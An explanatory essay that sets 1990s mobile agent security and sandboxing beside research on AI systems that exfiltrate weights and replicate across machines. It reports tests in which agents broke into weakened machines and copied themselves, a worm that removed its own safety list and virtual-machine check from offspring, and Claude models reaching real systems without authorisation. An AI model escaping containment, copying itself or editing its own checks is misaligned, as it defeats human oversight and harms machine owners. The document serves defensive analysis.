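# What mobile agent security research teaches about containing self-copying AI systems

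## Mobile agents and self-copying AI systems

A mobile agent is a program that can pause its work on one computer, move across a network to another with its code and data, and resume where it stopped. Researchers and companies built dozens of mobile agent systems in the 1990s, mostly to search, shop or manage networks on a user's behalf. Running a stranger's program is risky, and so is sending one's own program to run on a stranger's computer. By the end of the decade there were several usable ways to protect a computer from a visiting program, but nobody found a general way to protect the program from the computer.

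AI systems have brought back both risks. A modern AI model is mainly a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. In controlled tests, some AI systems have also operated a computer well enough to install a working copy of themselves on another one. A developer trying to stop a model from being copied elsewhere, or a computer owner trying to keep one out, therefore faces questions that mobile agent researchers studied for a decade. How much of their work applies depends on how closely a self-copying AI system resembles a mobile agent.

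### One agent's trip

The term "mobile agent" came from the American company General Magic, according to *Languages for Mobile Agents* (Versteeg, 1997). The company's Telescript, which appeared in 1994, was the first mobile agent system (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, 2007). Telescript was both a programming language and the software that ran programs written in it. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains how it worked by following a small shopping agent on its trip.

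A user wants a product, but only below a certain price. The user's computer creates an agent and gives it the product's name and the price limit. Before leaving, the agent records the name and network address of its starting point. It then executes a "go" instruction, whose argument is a "ticket" stating the destination and the terms of the trip, such as an arrival deadline.

The host then takes over. A host is a computer with the software that runs agents (older papers often say "platform"). It stops the agent and packs up its code and state. The state is everything the agent has accumulated while running, including the values of its variables, its results so far, and its position in the program. The host and the destination host authenticate each other, for example by public-key cryptography, and the package is sent to the destination.

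A destination could refuse a Telescript agent. Every agent had an "authority", the person or organisation it represented. When an agent moved from one operator's machines to another's, the sending side had to prove that authority to the receiving side's satisfaction. A shop could also admit only the agents of certain authorities. If the trip failed, the "go" instruction returned an error, which the agent's own code handled. If the trip succeeded, the program continued from the next instruction on the new machine.

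At the warehouse in White's example, the agent requests the catalogue and receives a read-only version, so it can look up prices but not change them. The price is too high, so the agent waits. On the first of each month, the warehouse cuts all its prices by 5 per cent and signals the change to every agent present, and the shopping agent then checks the price again. Once the price has fallen far enough or the time allowed has run out, the agent returns home and reports. It keeps a tenth of its time and computing allowance in reserve for the journey. The user's computer can stay disconnected throughout.

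Mobile agents were meant to reduce the number of messages sent between machines. Usually, then as now, a program on the user's computer sends a request to a server, waits for the reply, and sends the next request. White gave the example of a user who wants to delete old files from a server. One exchange fetches the list of files and one more deletes each file, so deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages. For 500 files that is 1,002 messages, where an agent needs one trip. Versteeg's example was an agent that waits at a stock exchange for days or weeks until a share passes a set price. This takes two transmissions, compared with thousands if the exchange sends every sale to the user. The difference was large over a telephone line or an early wireless link, but it shrank as networks improved. In *D'Agents*, Gray, Cybenko and colleagues (2001) timed document searches done both ways and found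 that agents were faster on slow links but slower on a network running at 100 megabits per second.

White also had a more ambitious reason for using agents, which was to let anyone add a function to a network without asking the operator to build it, much as anyone could write software for a personal computer. Customers of an online service such as America Online could not install their own software on its servers, but they could add functions through agents if the servers accepted them.

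### How much of a program moves

Not all mobile code could do what the shopping agent did. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described a range. The Java applet, a small program that a web browser downloaded from a website, was at one end. Only its code travelled, so the applet started from the beginning on the user's machine, and it stayed there.

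Aglets, which IBM's Tokyo research laboratory first released in 1996, moved an agent's code together with the values of its variables. The system was built on Java, which gave a program no way to read its own execution stack, the record of which procedures are under way and what each is doing. Artima's *The Architecture of Aglets* explains that an agent therefore lost its stack and its exact position in the program when it moved. When the agent arrived, the system called a standard procedure. The programmer had to store beforehand, in variables, whatever the agent would need to resume its work.

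Sumatra, from the University of Maryland, did move the program's position. *Network-aware Mobile Programs* (Ranganathan, Acharya and colleagues, 1997) describes how it extended the Java interpreter so that a "go" call packaged the stack and the program counter, which marks the next instruction. Execution then resumed at the first instruction after the call. Agent Tcl, built at Dartmouth College on the scripting language Tcl, worked in much the same way. *Agent Tcl* (Gray, 1996) explains that when an agent calls "jump", the system captures its internal state, encrypts and signs it, and sends it to another server. That server authenticates the agent, gives it a new name and starts an interpreter, which restores the state and continues at the next statement. This required rewriting the core of Tcl, because the ordinary interpreter kept part of a script's position in memory that the script could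 not reach. The rewritten version ran about 20 per cent slower, and some things, including open files, still did not move with the agent.

Carzaniga and colleagues call the kind of mobility in Sumatra and Agent Tcl "strong" and the kind in Aglets "weak". Strong mobility was easier for programmers, but it required every host to install a modified interpreter. Most commercial systems offered only weak mobility.

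Telescript, the most complete of these systems, was also among the first to be abandoned. AT&T built its PersonaLink messaging service on Telescript for two handheld devices from Sony and Motorola. The service opened in September 1994, and AT&T (1996) announced that it would close on 30 August 1996, citing a move from proprietary networks to the Internet. By the end of 1997, General Magic had dropped Telescript for Odyssey, a less capable Java-based successor. Karnik and Tripathi (1997), in *Design Issues in Mobile Agent Programming Systems*, attribute Telescript's commercial failure mainly to programmers' reluctance to learn a new language. Agent Tcl lasted longer. Its developers released it publicly in 1995, later added Java and Scheme, and renamed it D'Agents.

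Enthusiasm remained high at the time despite all this. By 2000, a list kept at the University of Stuttgart included 72 mobile agent systems. Kotz and Gray (1999) wrote in *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet* that nearly all major Internet sites would probably accept mobile code or mobile agents within a few years. Mobile code did spread, mainly in web pages, but the sites never accepted mobile agents.

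### The NIST report

The NIST report is the most convenient single account of the threats that mobile agent researchers thought they faced. NIST withdrew it on 1 August 2018, as one of eleven outdated publications, noting that technology had become much more complex than the environment the report covered. That is a fair reason not to follow it as guidance, but its classification of threats is still useful because it is based on who attacks whom, not on any particular product.

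Jansen and Karygiannis distinguish four kinds of attack. An agent may attack its host by posing as another agent, using up the machine's resources or reading data it has no right to. A host may attack an agent it is running by watching every instruction, altering the agent's data, delaying it or ending it without notice. Agents on the same host may attack each other, as when one poses as a well-known shop and collects credit card numbers. Attacks may also come from elsewhere on the network, as when someone intercepts an agent in transit, copies it and releases the copies, so that one order to buy becomes several.

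That interception is the closest the classification comes to treating copying as a danger, and in that case an outsider does the copying. Self-copying was an ordinary feature of mobile agents. Karnik and Tripathi list a "clone" command among the basic tools of agent programming, useful for sending identical agents to several hosts at once. The classification also has no separate category for an agent that works against its own owner. White had noticed the possibility, writing that an errant or malicious agent threatens its own authority as well as the machines it visits, but the NIST report mostly treats agent and owner as one party with one set of interests, an assumption that is in doubt for AI systems.

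Most agent systems of the period also shared three assumptions, which Jansen and Karygiannis set out before turning to any defence:

1. The agent can trust its home host, the machine where it starts.
2. The home host, and any other host trusted equally, has no exploitable flaws and behaves honestly.
3. Public-key signatures work. The owner of a private key can sign a program, anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, and there is a reliable system of certificates saying whose key is whose.

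These assumptions were reasonable for a company sending agents among its own offices, but they fit the AI cases badly. If a model copies itself out of its developer's systems, the home host is attacked by the program that was supposed to trust it. A break-in on someone else's machine usually exploits the kind of flaw that the second assumption rules out. Signatures can identify a program to a host that checks them, but a thief who runs a stolen model on his own computer has no reason to check.

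### What an AI system has to copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Most leading companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model as a service, while open-weight models have weights that anyone can download. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them, by a person or by the model itself.

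On their own, a model's weights only turn an input into an output. To act on a computer, a model needs a harness, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The harness sends the model some text, looks for a command in the reply, runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An AI agent's state is therefore mostly text, consisting of the conversation so far and any files the agent keeps as notes.

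This removes the need to capture the point a running program has reached, which was the difficulty that separated Aglets from Agent Tcl. A second copy of the model can read the conversation and continue from there. The copy works from the same record as the original, but it may make a different next choice because models usually select their words partly at random.

Autonomous replication occurs when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, and the copy can do the same. This does not require weight exfiltration if the model's weights are already public. Exfiltration can also happen without replication, as when a human thief copies the weights and keeps the model off any network. Most mobile agents moved between hosts instead of replicating. The shopping agent, for example, left its first host when it moved to the warehouse. A replicating system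 keeps running on the original machine as well as the new one, so shutting down one machine may accomplish very little.

A system can make such a copy in three ways, which differ greatly in what the system has to transfer. It can send its weights along with the harness. It can send only the harness and its text files, and have the new host download public weights once the harness is running. Or it can use harness-only copying, in which it copies the harness and leaves the model where it is, and the new copy reaches the model over the network through a provider's service, as any paying customer does.

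Mobile agent designers had faced a similar choice about code. Gray and colleagues recount that some systems sent all of an agent's code with it, while others sent the data and let the destination fetch the code from the previous host or a separate code server. The Dartmouth group sent everything so that an agent would not depend on a machine it had left. A code server at least freed the agent from its previous host, and public weights on a download site do the same for an AI system. Harness-only copying leaves the copy permanently dependent on the model provider, which can stop answering its calls. The copy must call the provider at every step, the same request-and-reply pattern that Telescript was meant to eliminate.

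AI models are much larger than the mobile agents used in early experiments. In the tests by Gray and colleagues at Dartmouth, the agent's code was 3.2 kilobytes, and the whole package sent across the network, including state, was about 16.5 kilobytes. A model with 70 billion weights, a middling size for an open-weight model, takes up 140 gigabytes at the common two bytes per weight, or about 8.5 million times as much. The largest open-weight models have reached a trillion weights, or two terabytes at the same precision. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts these sizes to a quarter, with some loss of quality, but the files are still millions of times larger than the agent. At 10 megabits per second, one of the link speeds the Dartmouth group used, their agent would take about a hundredth of a second to transfer and the 140-gigabyte file about 31 hours. At a gigabit per second, the file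 would take about 19 minutes.

A harness is much closer in size to the old mobile agents. Suppose it has 5,000 lines of code at 40 characters each, and a saved conversation of 100,000 words. The total is roughly 800 kilobytes, about fifty times the size of the Dartmouth agent and less than a photograph from a modern phone. When the new host downloads public weights, the 140 gigabytes come from a public site, not from the machine running the original, so only the harness would count toward a cap on that machine's outgoing data.

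A copy that runs its own weights needs suitable hardware as well as a connection. The machines in the Dartmouth tests had 256 megabytes of memory each, and the agent fitted easily. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model alone would need more than 500 times that much memory. But a harness that calls a provider's service can run on almost any computer.

### Who plays which part

The older terms agent, host and owner still apply, but who fills each role varies by case. A developer whose weights are stolen is in the position of an agent's owner in the 1990s, with something valuable now running on a hostile machine. If the model did the copying, then just before that the developer was also the host that needed protection from its agent. A cloud company that rents out machines is a willing host, though it may know its customer only by a payment, while the owner of a hacked machine never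 agreed to run anything. When only the harness is copied, one computer hosts the harness and the provider's computers host the model, and the two may be connected only by an account.

| Case | Agent | Host | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen from a developer | The weights, taken by a person or by the model itself | The developer's machines, then the thief's or whichever machines the model reaches | The developer |
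| Copy on rented machines | Harness and weights, carried along or downloaded on arrival | A cloud company's machines | The cloud company |
| Copy on broken-into machines | Harness and weights, carried along or downloaded on arrival | Machines whose owners never agreed to run it | The machines' owners |
| Harness-only copying | Harness and its text files | Any computer for the harness; the provider's machines for the model | The model's provider, and the owner of the computer running the harness |

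## What self-copying AI systems have done in tests

Computer worms already copy themselves from machine to machine without permission or human help. In 2017 the worm WannaCry encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Such a worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so owners can stop it by repairing the few flaws it relies on. An AI system might instead find a different way into each machine and work out on the spot how to get itself running there.

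Five research groups published the main tests of that possibility between December 2024 and October 2026. Their results are easy to misread because in some tests the model that directed the copying was not the model whose weights were copied, and every group left out defences that a well-run network would have.

### The first tests

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Xudong Pan, reported the earliest successes in December 2024. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, a harness and told each to start a second running copy of itself on the same computer. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine. Neither model was among the best of its day, and the blogger bernardogv notes in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that the group picked them to show that copying did not require a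 leading model. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded, some using models with only 14 billion parameters (weights).

Copying itself on the same machine was much easier for the system than moving to another host. The weights were already there, the system already had permission to run commands, and it didn't have to get past a login or a wary owner. The process resembled the "clone" command of the 1990s agent systems, but nobody had written such a command here, so the model had to work out which files and running processes made up a working copy of itself, then rebuild them in about thirty steps.

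In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tests the abilities a model would need to spread unaided. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining money or computing power, getting model weights out of a system, installing the model on new machines and keeping it there for long periods. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though all the models' abilities were improving fast. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They had more trouble passing the identity checks that some services require of new customers and setting up copies that would keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had better than even odds of solving a task within ten tries in 15 of the 20 families.

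Scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to whether a model can copy itself from start to finish. A model that completes each of ten steps 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, unless it notices its failures and tries again. The AI Security Institute still saw a reason to test the separate tasks early, because uncontrolled replication might be especially hard to reverse.

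### Breaking into other machines

Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, released on 7 May 2026, an agent on one machine had to break into a second through a flaw in a web application, then start a model there with a copy of its own harness and instructions. A working copy could repeat the process against another machine. The researchers had deliberately built four kinds of flaw into the targets.

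| Model giving the orders | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | About 5% |

The middle column matters most for weight exfiltration. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT cannot reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen's weights instead. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude breaks into a weak machine and installs a model on it, and is not evidence that Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic. The improvement also would not carry over to the second generation, which runs on Qwen and would presumably succeed about as often as Qwen does.

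Only the Qwen models copied themselves in the full sense. The smaller one did better, possibly because the larger one uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each word it produces. The smaller model ran on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that is expensive for a household but ordinary for a company or university.

Palisade presented the work as a first, and Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported it as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The claim is fair if replication has to include breaking into another computer, since the Fudan systems had already copied themselves, but only on their own machine.

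The agents had a good deal of help. According to the website Live in the Future, the researchers explicitly told them to replicate, the harness ran their commands without human approval, and every target had a GPU able to run the model. The targets ran no intrusion-prevention software, which detects and blocks attacks, and they had flaws that a competent administrator would have repaired.

Palisade also built a public simulator that projects its measured success rates and copying times onto a larger network. Under the most favourable conditions, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent grows to 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper bound. Growth at that rate requires every copy to always have a new vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU within reach.

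*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The researchers released an AI-driven worm on a closed network of 33 virtual machines fifteen times, leaving it alone for seven days each time. The machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices, and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm began on one machine with no knowledge of the others. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to fit on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

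When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it set up a local copy of the model there. On a machine without one, it installed only the harness, which sent its prompts to a captured machine with a GPU and switched to another if that machine went down. This second method resembles harness-only copying, except that the model runs on another hijacked computer, so no AI company can cut off the copy's access to it.

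At the start, however, the worm had no GPU machine inside the network. The researchers ran its reasoning on machines outside the network, which represented victims it had captured earlier. The experiment therefore began partway through an outbreak and did not test whether a worm could establish itself from a single ordinary computer.

On average, the worm found 31.3 exploitable flaws per run, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and set up copies on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the 33-machine network. Guan and colleagues report that it took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent; their figure is the number of machines captured divided by the number of flaws found. Results varied moderately between runs, with a spread of 3.2 machines around the average for copying. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, with later copies made by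 earlier copies rather than directly by the one the researchers had started.

The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. This was its clearest advantage over a conventional worm, whose author must build in each method beforehand. A fix for the flaw that WannaCry used had been available for months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. A worm that can act on a warning within days leaves organisations much less time to install a fix.

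The model did this with help from the harness. Earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak to spread, and Guan and colleagues confirm many of the weaknesses: such models repeat failed attacks, lose track of what they have discovered and write faulty code. The harness compensated by splitting the work into stages, keeping records and supplying reference material when the model needed it. Individual attacks still failed often. The worm spread as far as it did because many copies were active at once and kept returning to difficult machines.

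That finding makes it harder to judge a model's danger from its weights, because the same public model might have scored as harmless in a simpler harness. A developer testing a model before release can only try the harnesses that exist at the time. If somebody later writes a better one, the developer cannot recall the weights.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test network favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, whereas a real company would have a few vulnerable machines among many hardened ones. No machine ran active defence software. The worm did not conceal itself, because the researchers had deliberately left out anything that would make it harder to detect or remove. They confined it using controls outside the virtual machines, where it could not interfere with them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside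 review of such attacks, rates the experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that ordinary measures such as patching and isolating machines would still interrupt the spread.

Even on this easy network, the worm took a week to reach about twenty machines. If it had grown steadily, it would have doubled roughly every 38 hours, compared with every 53 minutes in Palisade's simulator. The worm was slower partly because the network was small, so it soon ran short of new targets. The simulator's figure depends heavily on the assumption that targets never run out.

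### Television boxes and a chain of eight machines

The Palisade and Toronto systems both needed data-centre GPUs, which are relatively few and usually have an owner who notices when they are busy. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, looked at whether cheap household devices could be used instead. On 12 October 2026, they reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be only months from being able to replicate on products such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes. They based this on several separate experiments, which news coverage often conflated.

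*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment that ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on fifteen real television boxes, each costing about $55 and with 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the model, so the researchers divided it among all fifteen, and each box performed part of the calculation and passed the result on. The model worked, but people had divided and installed it, and nothing copied itself in this experiment.

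It was also slow. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 500-token reply would take 21 minutes. If a model needed to write 100,000 tokens to find a new device and set up a copy on it, the writing alone would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double in number.

Such slow machines could be a concern because there are so many of them. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, recounts Zhou and Freeman's comparison with Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than two million, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. In groups of fifteen, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model. According to the report, these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as many as 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. That figure assumes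 somewhat faster boxes than those in the experiment. At the experiment's rate of 0.39 tokens per second per group, the total would be about 52,000. Either way, the total computing power is modest, but it would be difficult to defend against because it would be spread over two million homes.

A second experiment tested whether a model could overcome a practical obstacle to copying, which is getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to set up the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on nine types of hardware, from a hobbyist's circuit board to a gaming PC, and succeeded on eight. This ability is the biggest difference between AI systems and the mobile agents of the 1990s, which needed a host with the right interpreter already installed. A model that can install its own software needs only a machine with enough memory and permission to run commands.

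The small model did better when it could read notes from earlier attempts on what they had tried and where they had failed. In a run of six generations, its success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first to between 61 and 84 per cent in the later ones, without retraining. These notes are part of the agent's state, so a copy that carries them is more capable than a copy of the same model without them. The small model could also ask a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. According to 华尔街见闻, this did not help, because the small model could not identify what to ask when it got stuck.

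A third experiment tested replication on eight cloud computers behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. The researchers placed a worm on one and had it find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test that completed the full cycle. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence, roughly as expected, since the chance of an error grows with the number of steps.

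Two simplifications made this much easier than real replication. The imitation devices accepted connections without any login, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. Only the small Llama was copied to each device, and it did not direct the copying. Unplugging the server would therefore have stopped the copying, whereas Zhou and Freeman warn of a replicator with no central point to switch off.

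Their warning therefore depends on a forecast. They estimated that, if small open-weight models kept improving at their recent rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, though they call the estimate rough. The Dispute Index listed no follow-up test when it last updated the case on 19 October, and in early December the forecast date was still some weeks away. If a small model does match GLM-5.2, it will have done so on machines with no login. It would still have to direct an outbreak from hardware like the fifteen television boxes, at a few hundred words every fifteen minutes, and none of Anthropic's three experiments combined those conditions.

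### How realistic were the tests?

Security specialists were mostly unimpressed by Palisade's study. The independent expert Michał Woźniak said he would not lose any sleep over it, according to *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, an article on the AI-written news site The Slop. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less dismissive, but they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about models spreading on their own.

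Anthropic's post drew sharper criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed and still hadn't demonstrated the headline's claim. He objected that their own testing software launched the agents, that they told the agents to spread, and that they left the target machines open. In his view, the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when a capability arrives.

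Kurtzer is largely right about the eight-machine experiment. Connecting to a machine that requires no login is not breaking in, and a model that stays on its server while installing a different model has not copied its own weights. But the objection does not apply to the Toronto worm, which exploited real software flaws and ran its own model on the machines it captured. Palisade's Qwen agents also broke in and copied their own weights, though less reliably. Anthropic's experiments add narrower evidence about how little hardware a model needs and how well it handles unfamiliar devices.

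The complaint about easy targets applies to all the break-in tests. Guan and colleagues answer that the kinds of flaws they planted are common in company networks, where software is often outdated or carelessly configured, though they say the density of flaws was artificial. They set out to learn whether the worm could adapt to realistic flaws, but did not test whether it could find the few weak machines on a well-kept network or evade someone looking for it. The evidence is stronger for cheap household devices, since Kimwolf captured more than two million of them without an AI model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* also reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during testing, so AI models can break into machines that researchers have not deliberately weakened.

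Whether an outbreak grows depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts each copy gets. It grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one new working copy before somebody removes it. With a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy that gets ten attempts produces about three successors on average. If a defender removes it after two attempts, the average falls to 0.66 and the outbreak dies out. Even a success rate of 81 per cent can't sustain an outbreak if each copy gets only one attempt. The researchers left out active defences, which gave their systems many more attempts than a monitored network would allow. This probably inflated the results more than the weakness of any single target did.

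The size of a model's weights also makes copying them easier to detect. At two bytes per weight, Palisade's smaller Qwen model takes up about 54 gigabytes and the larger one about 244. Even a compressed model with a few billion parameters takes up several gigabytes. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the risk of detection, suggesting that a network operator could easily spot a television box that suddenly began moving files of that size. But this depends on someone monitoring the traffic, and while a company's security team may well notice a large transfer between two of its servers, most households have nobody watching a television box's traffic. On machines without a GPU, the Toronto worm copied only its harness, so there was no large transfer of weights to notice.

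Kurtzer's remaining objection, that the systems only did what the researchers told them to do, is correct for all the tests. The tests measured whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try without being told to. This distinction matters a lot to a developer who wants to know whether its own model might escape, but very little to the owner of a hijacked machine, because a criminal can download the open-weight models that copied themselves and give them the same instruction.

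## Sandboxing

A sandbox is a restricted environment that lets a program run but limits what it can read, change or contact. Hosts in the 1990s needed sandboxes because they ran mobile agents that strangers had written. AI developers need them today to test models that can break into other machines.

Security engineers already had a standard for judging such a barrier when mobile agents appeared. The host gives each program an isolated area, and a component called a reference monitor rules on every attempt to reach anything outside it. Jansen and Karygiannis list three requirements for a reference monitor:

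1. It checks every access, and no program can go around it.
2. No program can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test.

The third requirement supports the other two, since nobody can show that a barrier has no gaps if it is too large to examine.

### Confining a program in the 1990s

Computers normally keep programs apart with hardware. The processor gives each program its own memory and stops it from accessing any other program's. This is slow when two programs exchange data often, because the processor has to switch between them each time. In 1993 Robert Wahbe and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how to isolate programs in software instead. Their method, software-based fault isolation, rewrites an untrusted program before it runs so that it can write only to its own data and jump only to its own code.

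The host first gives the program a segment, a block of memory whose addresses all begin with the same digits. Suppose addresses have eight hexadecimal digits and the program's data occupies every address beginning with 2A. The host inserts two instructions before each one that writes to memory. The first replaces the first two digits of the address with zeros, and the second changes those zeros to 2A. The address 2A001234 stays the same. If the program tries to write to 7F001234, which belongs to the host, it writes to 2A001234 instead and damages only its own data.

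A malicious program could try to skip the inserted instructions by jumping straight to the write. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues set aside a register, one of the processor's few built-in storage slots, for the corrected address. Writes use only that register, and only the inserted instructions can change it. A program that jumps ahead therefore still writes to a valid address, the last one the register held. In their tests, confining writes and jumps slowed programs by about 4 per cent on average, while confining reads as well slowed them considerably more. Jansen and Karygiannis thought the method was ideal when the host trusts most of the code, because trusted code runs without the extra instructions.

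Fault isolation keeps a program from corrupting the host's memory, but a mobile agent could also do harm with ordinary commands, such as one that deletes a file. Safe interpreters restricted access to those commands. Early in its development, Agent Tcl used Safe Tcl, which ran two interpreters side by side. The agent's script ran in the "safe" interpreter, which had no harmful commands of its own. If the script tried to open a file, the main interpreter checked the request against the host's policy and either carried it out or refused it. A host could set up several safe interpreters with different policies.

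The protection was only as good as the policy, and Jansen and Karygiannis warn that writing a good policy takes skill. They add that most scripting languages of the time had no explicit security model, so security depended heavily on choices programmers made while building the interpreter.

Java combined three mechanisms to contain downloaded programs. Before a program ran, a verifier checked its bytecode, the intermediate form in which Java programs are distributed, for violations of the language's rules, such as treating an ordinary number as a memory address. Java also kept downloaded code in a separate name space so that a hostile program could not replace a trusted component by taking its name. A security manager approved or denied each request for a file, a network connection or another system resource. Jansen and Karygiannis compare the security manager to a reference monitor. However,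 Java had no good way to limit how much memory or processor time a program used.

The three mechanisms depended on one another. The security manager was itself written in Java, so a program that got past the verifier could interfere with it. In 1996 Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton University described several flaws in the first web browsers that ran Java. Some let an applet contact machines it was not supposed to reach. The most serious let an applet confuse the system about which of two components a name referred to. This broke the language's rules and allowed the applet to do anything the user could. Browser makers repaired the flaws, but the researchers thought the design itself was at fault. Java had no precise definition that the verifier could be checked against, and its security depended on code scattered through a large system, so it failed the third requirement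 for a reference monitor. The researchers concluded that Java needed substantial redesign.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed proof-carrying code, which moves most of the work to the program's supplier. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier writes a mathematical proof that the program obeys the policy and sends it with the program. The host itself derives from the code what the proof must establish, then checks the proof line by line. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small. Once the proof passes, the program runs at full speed without further checks.

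The host does not need to trust the supplier or know who it is. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that if someone alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. They also list obstacles: suppliers needed software to help produce the proofs, the proofs could become very large, each proof applied to only one type of machine, and the industry had no standard way to write a policy. Necula and Lee's first examples, short programs that decide which network messages to keep, were much simpler than a shopping agent.

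These methods could still protect a host from a badly written harness, but they do little to contain the model. A supplier could prove in advance that the harness never corrupts memory, but the proof can't cover what the model's commands will do, because the model writes them as it works. Testers could limit the model to a short list of safe commands, as Safe Tcl did, but a model that has to write software or attack a practice target needs most of what a computer can do. Developers therefore tend to give an AI agent a whole computer and put the barrier around that computer.

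### A sandbox for a worm

The usual way to sandbox an agent is with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor creates the virtual machine and handles its requests for memory, storage and network access. An agent can have full administrator rights inside the virtual machine and still be unable to change the real computer's settings. A container is a lighter alternative that gives a program its own files but shares the real computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program escape.

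Guan and colleagues chose virtual machines for their AI-driven worm because they expected it to gain administrator rights on every machine it captured, which would let it switch off any protection inside that machine. Their single rule was that whatever enforces the containment must be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

As an extra precaution, the researchers had put a list of forbidden addresses in the worm's own code. Several times, a copy found the list and deleted the address it was about to attack. The code also checked at start-up that the worm was running in a virtual machine, but this check wrongly failed on two operating systems. On several occasions, a parent copy read the resulting error message, removed the check from its offspring's code and launched the offspring successfully. Nobody had told the worm to make either change. Neither change let it escape, because the real barrier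 was outside its code.

That barrier had four layers:

1. A firewall on the real machines blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines except for a few permitted kinds. Engineers call this "default-deny".
2. A proxy, a server that stands between a machine and the web, intercepted web requests. It answered them only with software packages and other material that the researchers had saved beforehand, so the worm could install software as if it were online.
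3. The laboratory's own servers could not open connections to the internet, so a request that slipped past the proxy would have gone nowhere.
4. Each copy needed a permit from a service on the real machine before it could start. This was to prevent a researcher from accidentally launching the worm on a laptop. Guan and colleagues do not count it as a security barrier, because anyone with the source code could delete the check.

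The layers overlapped on purpose. The firewall had to let web requests through to the proxy, so the second and third layers together had to contain that traffic. A separate program checked every minute that the rule sending web traffic to the proxy was still in place, and restored it if necessary.

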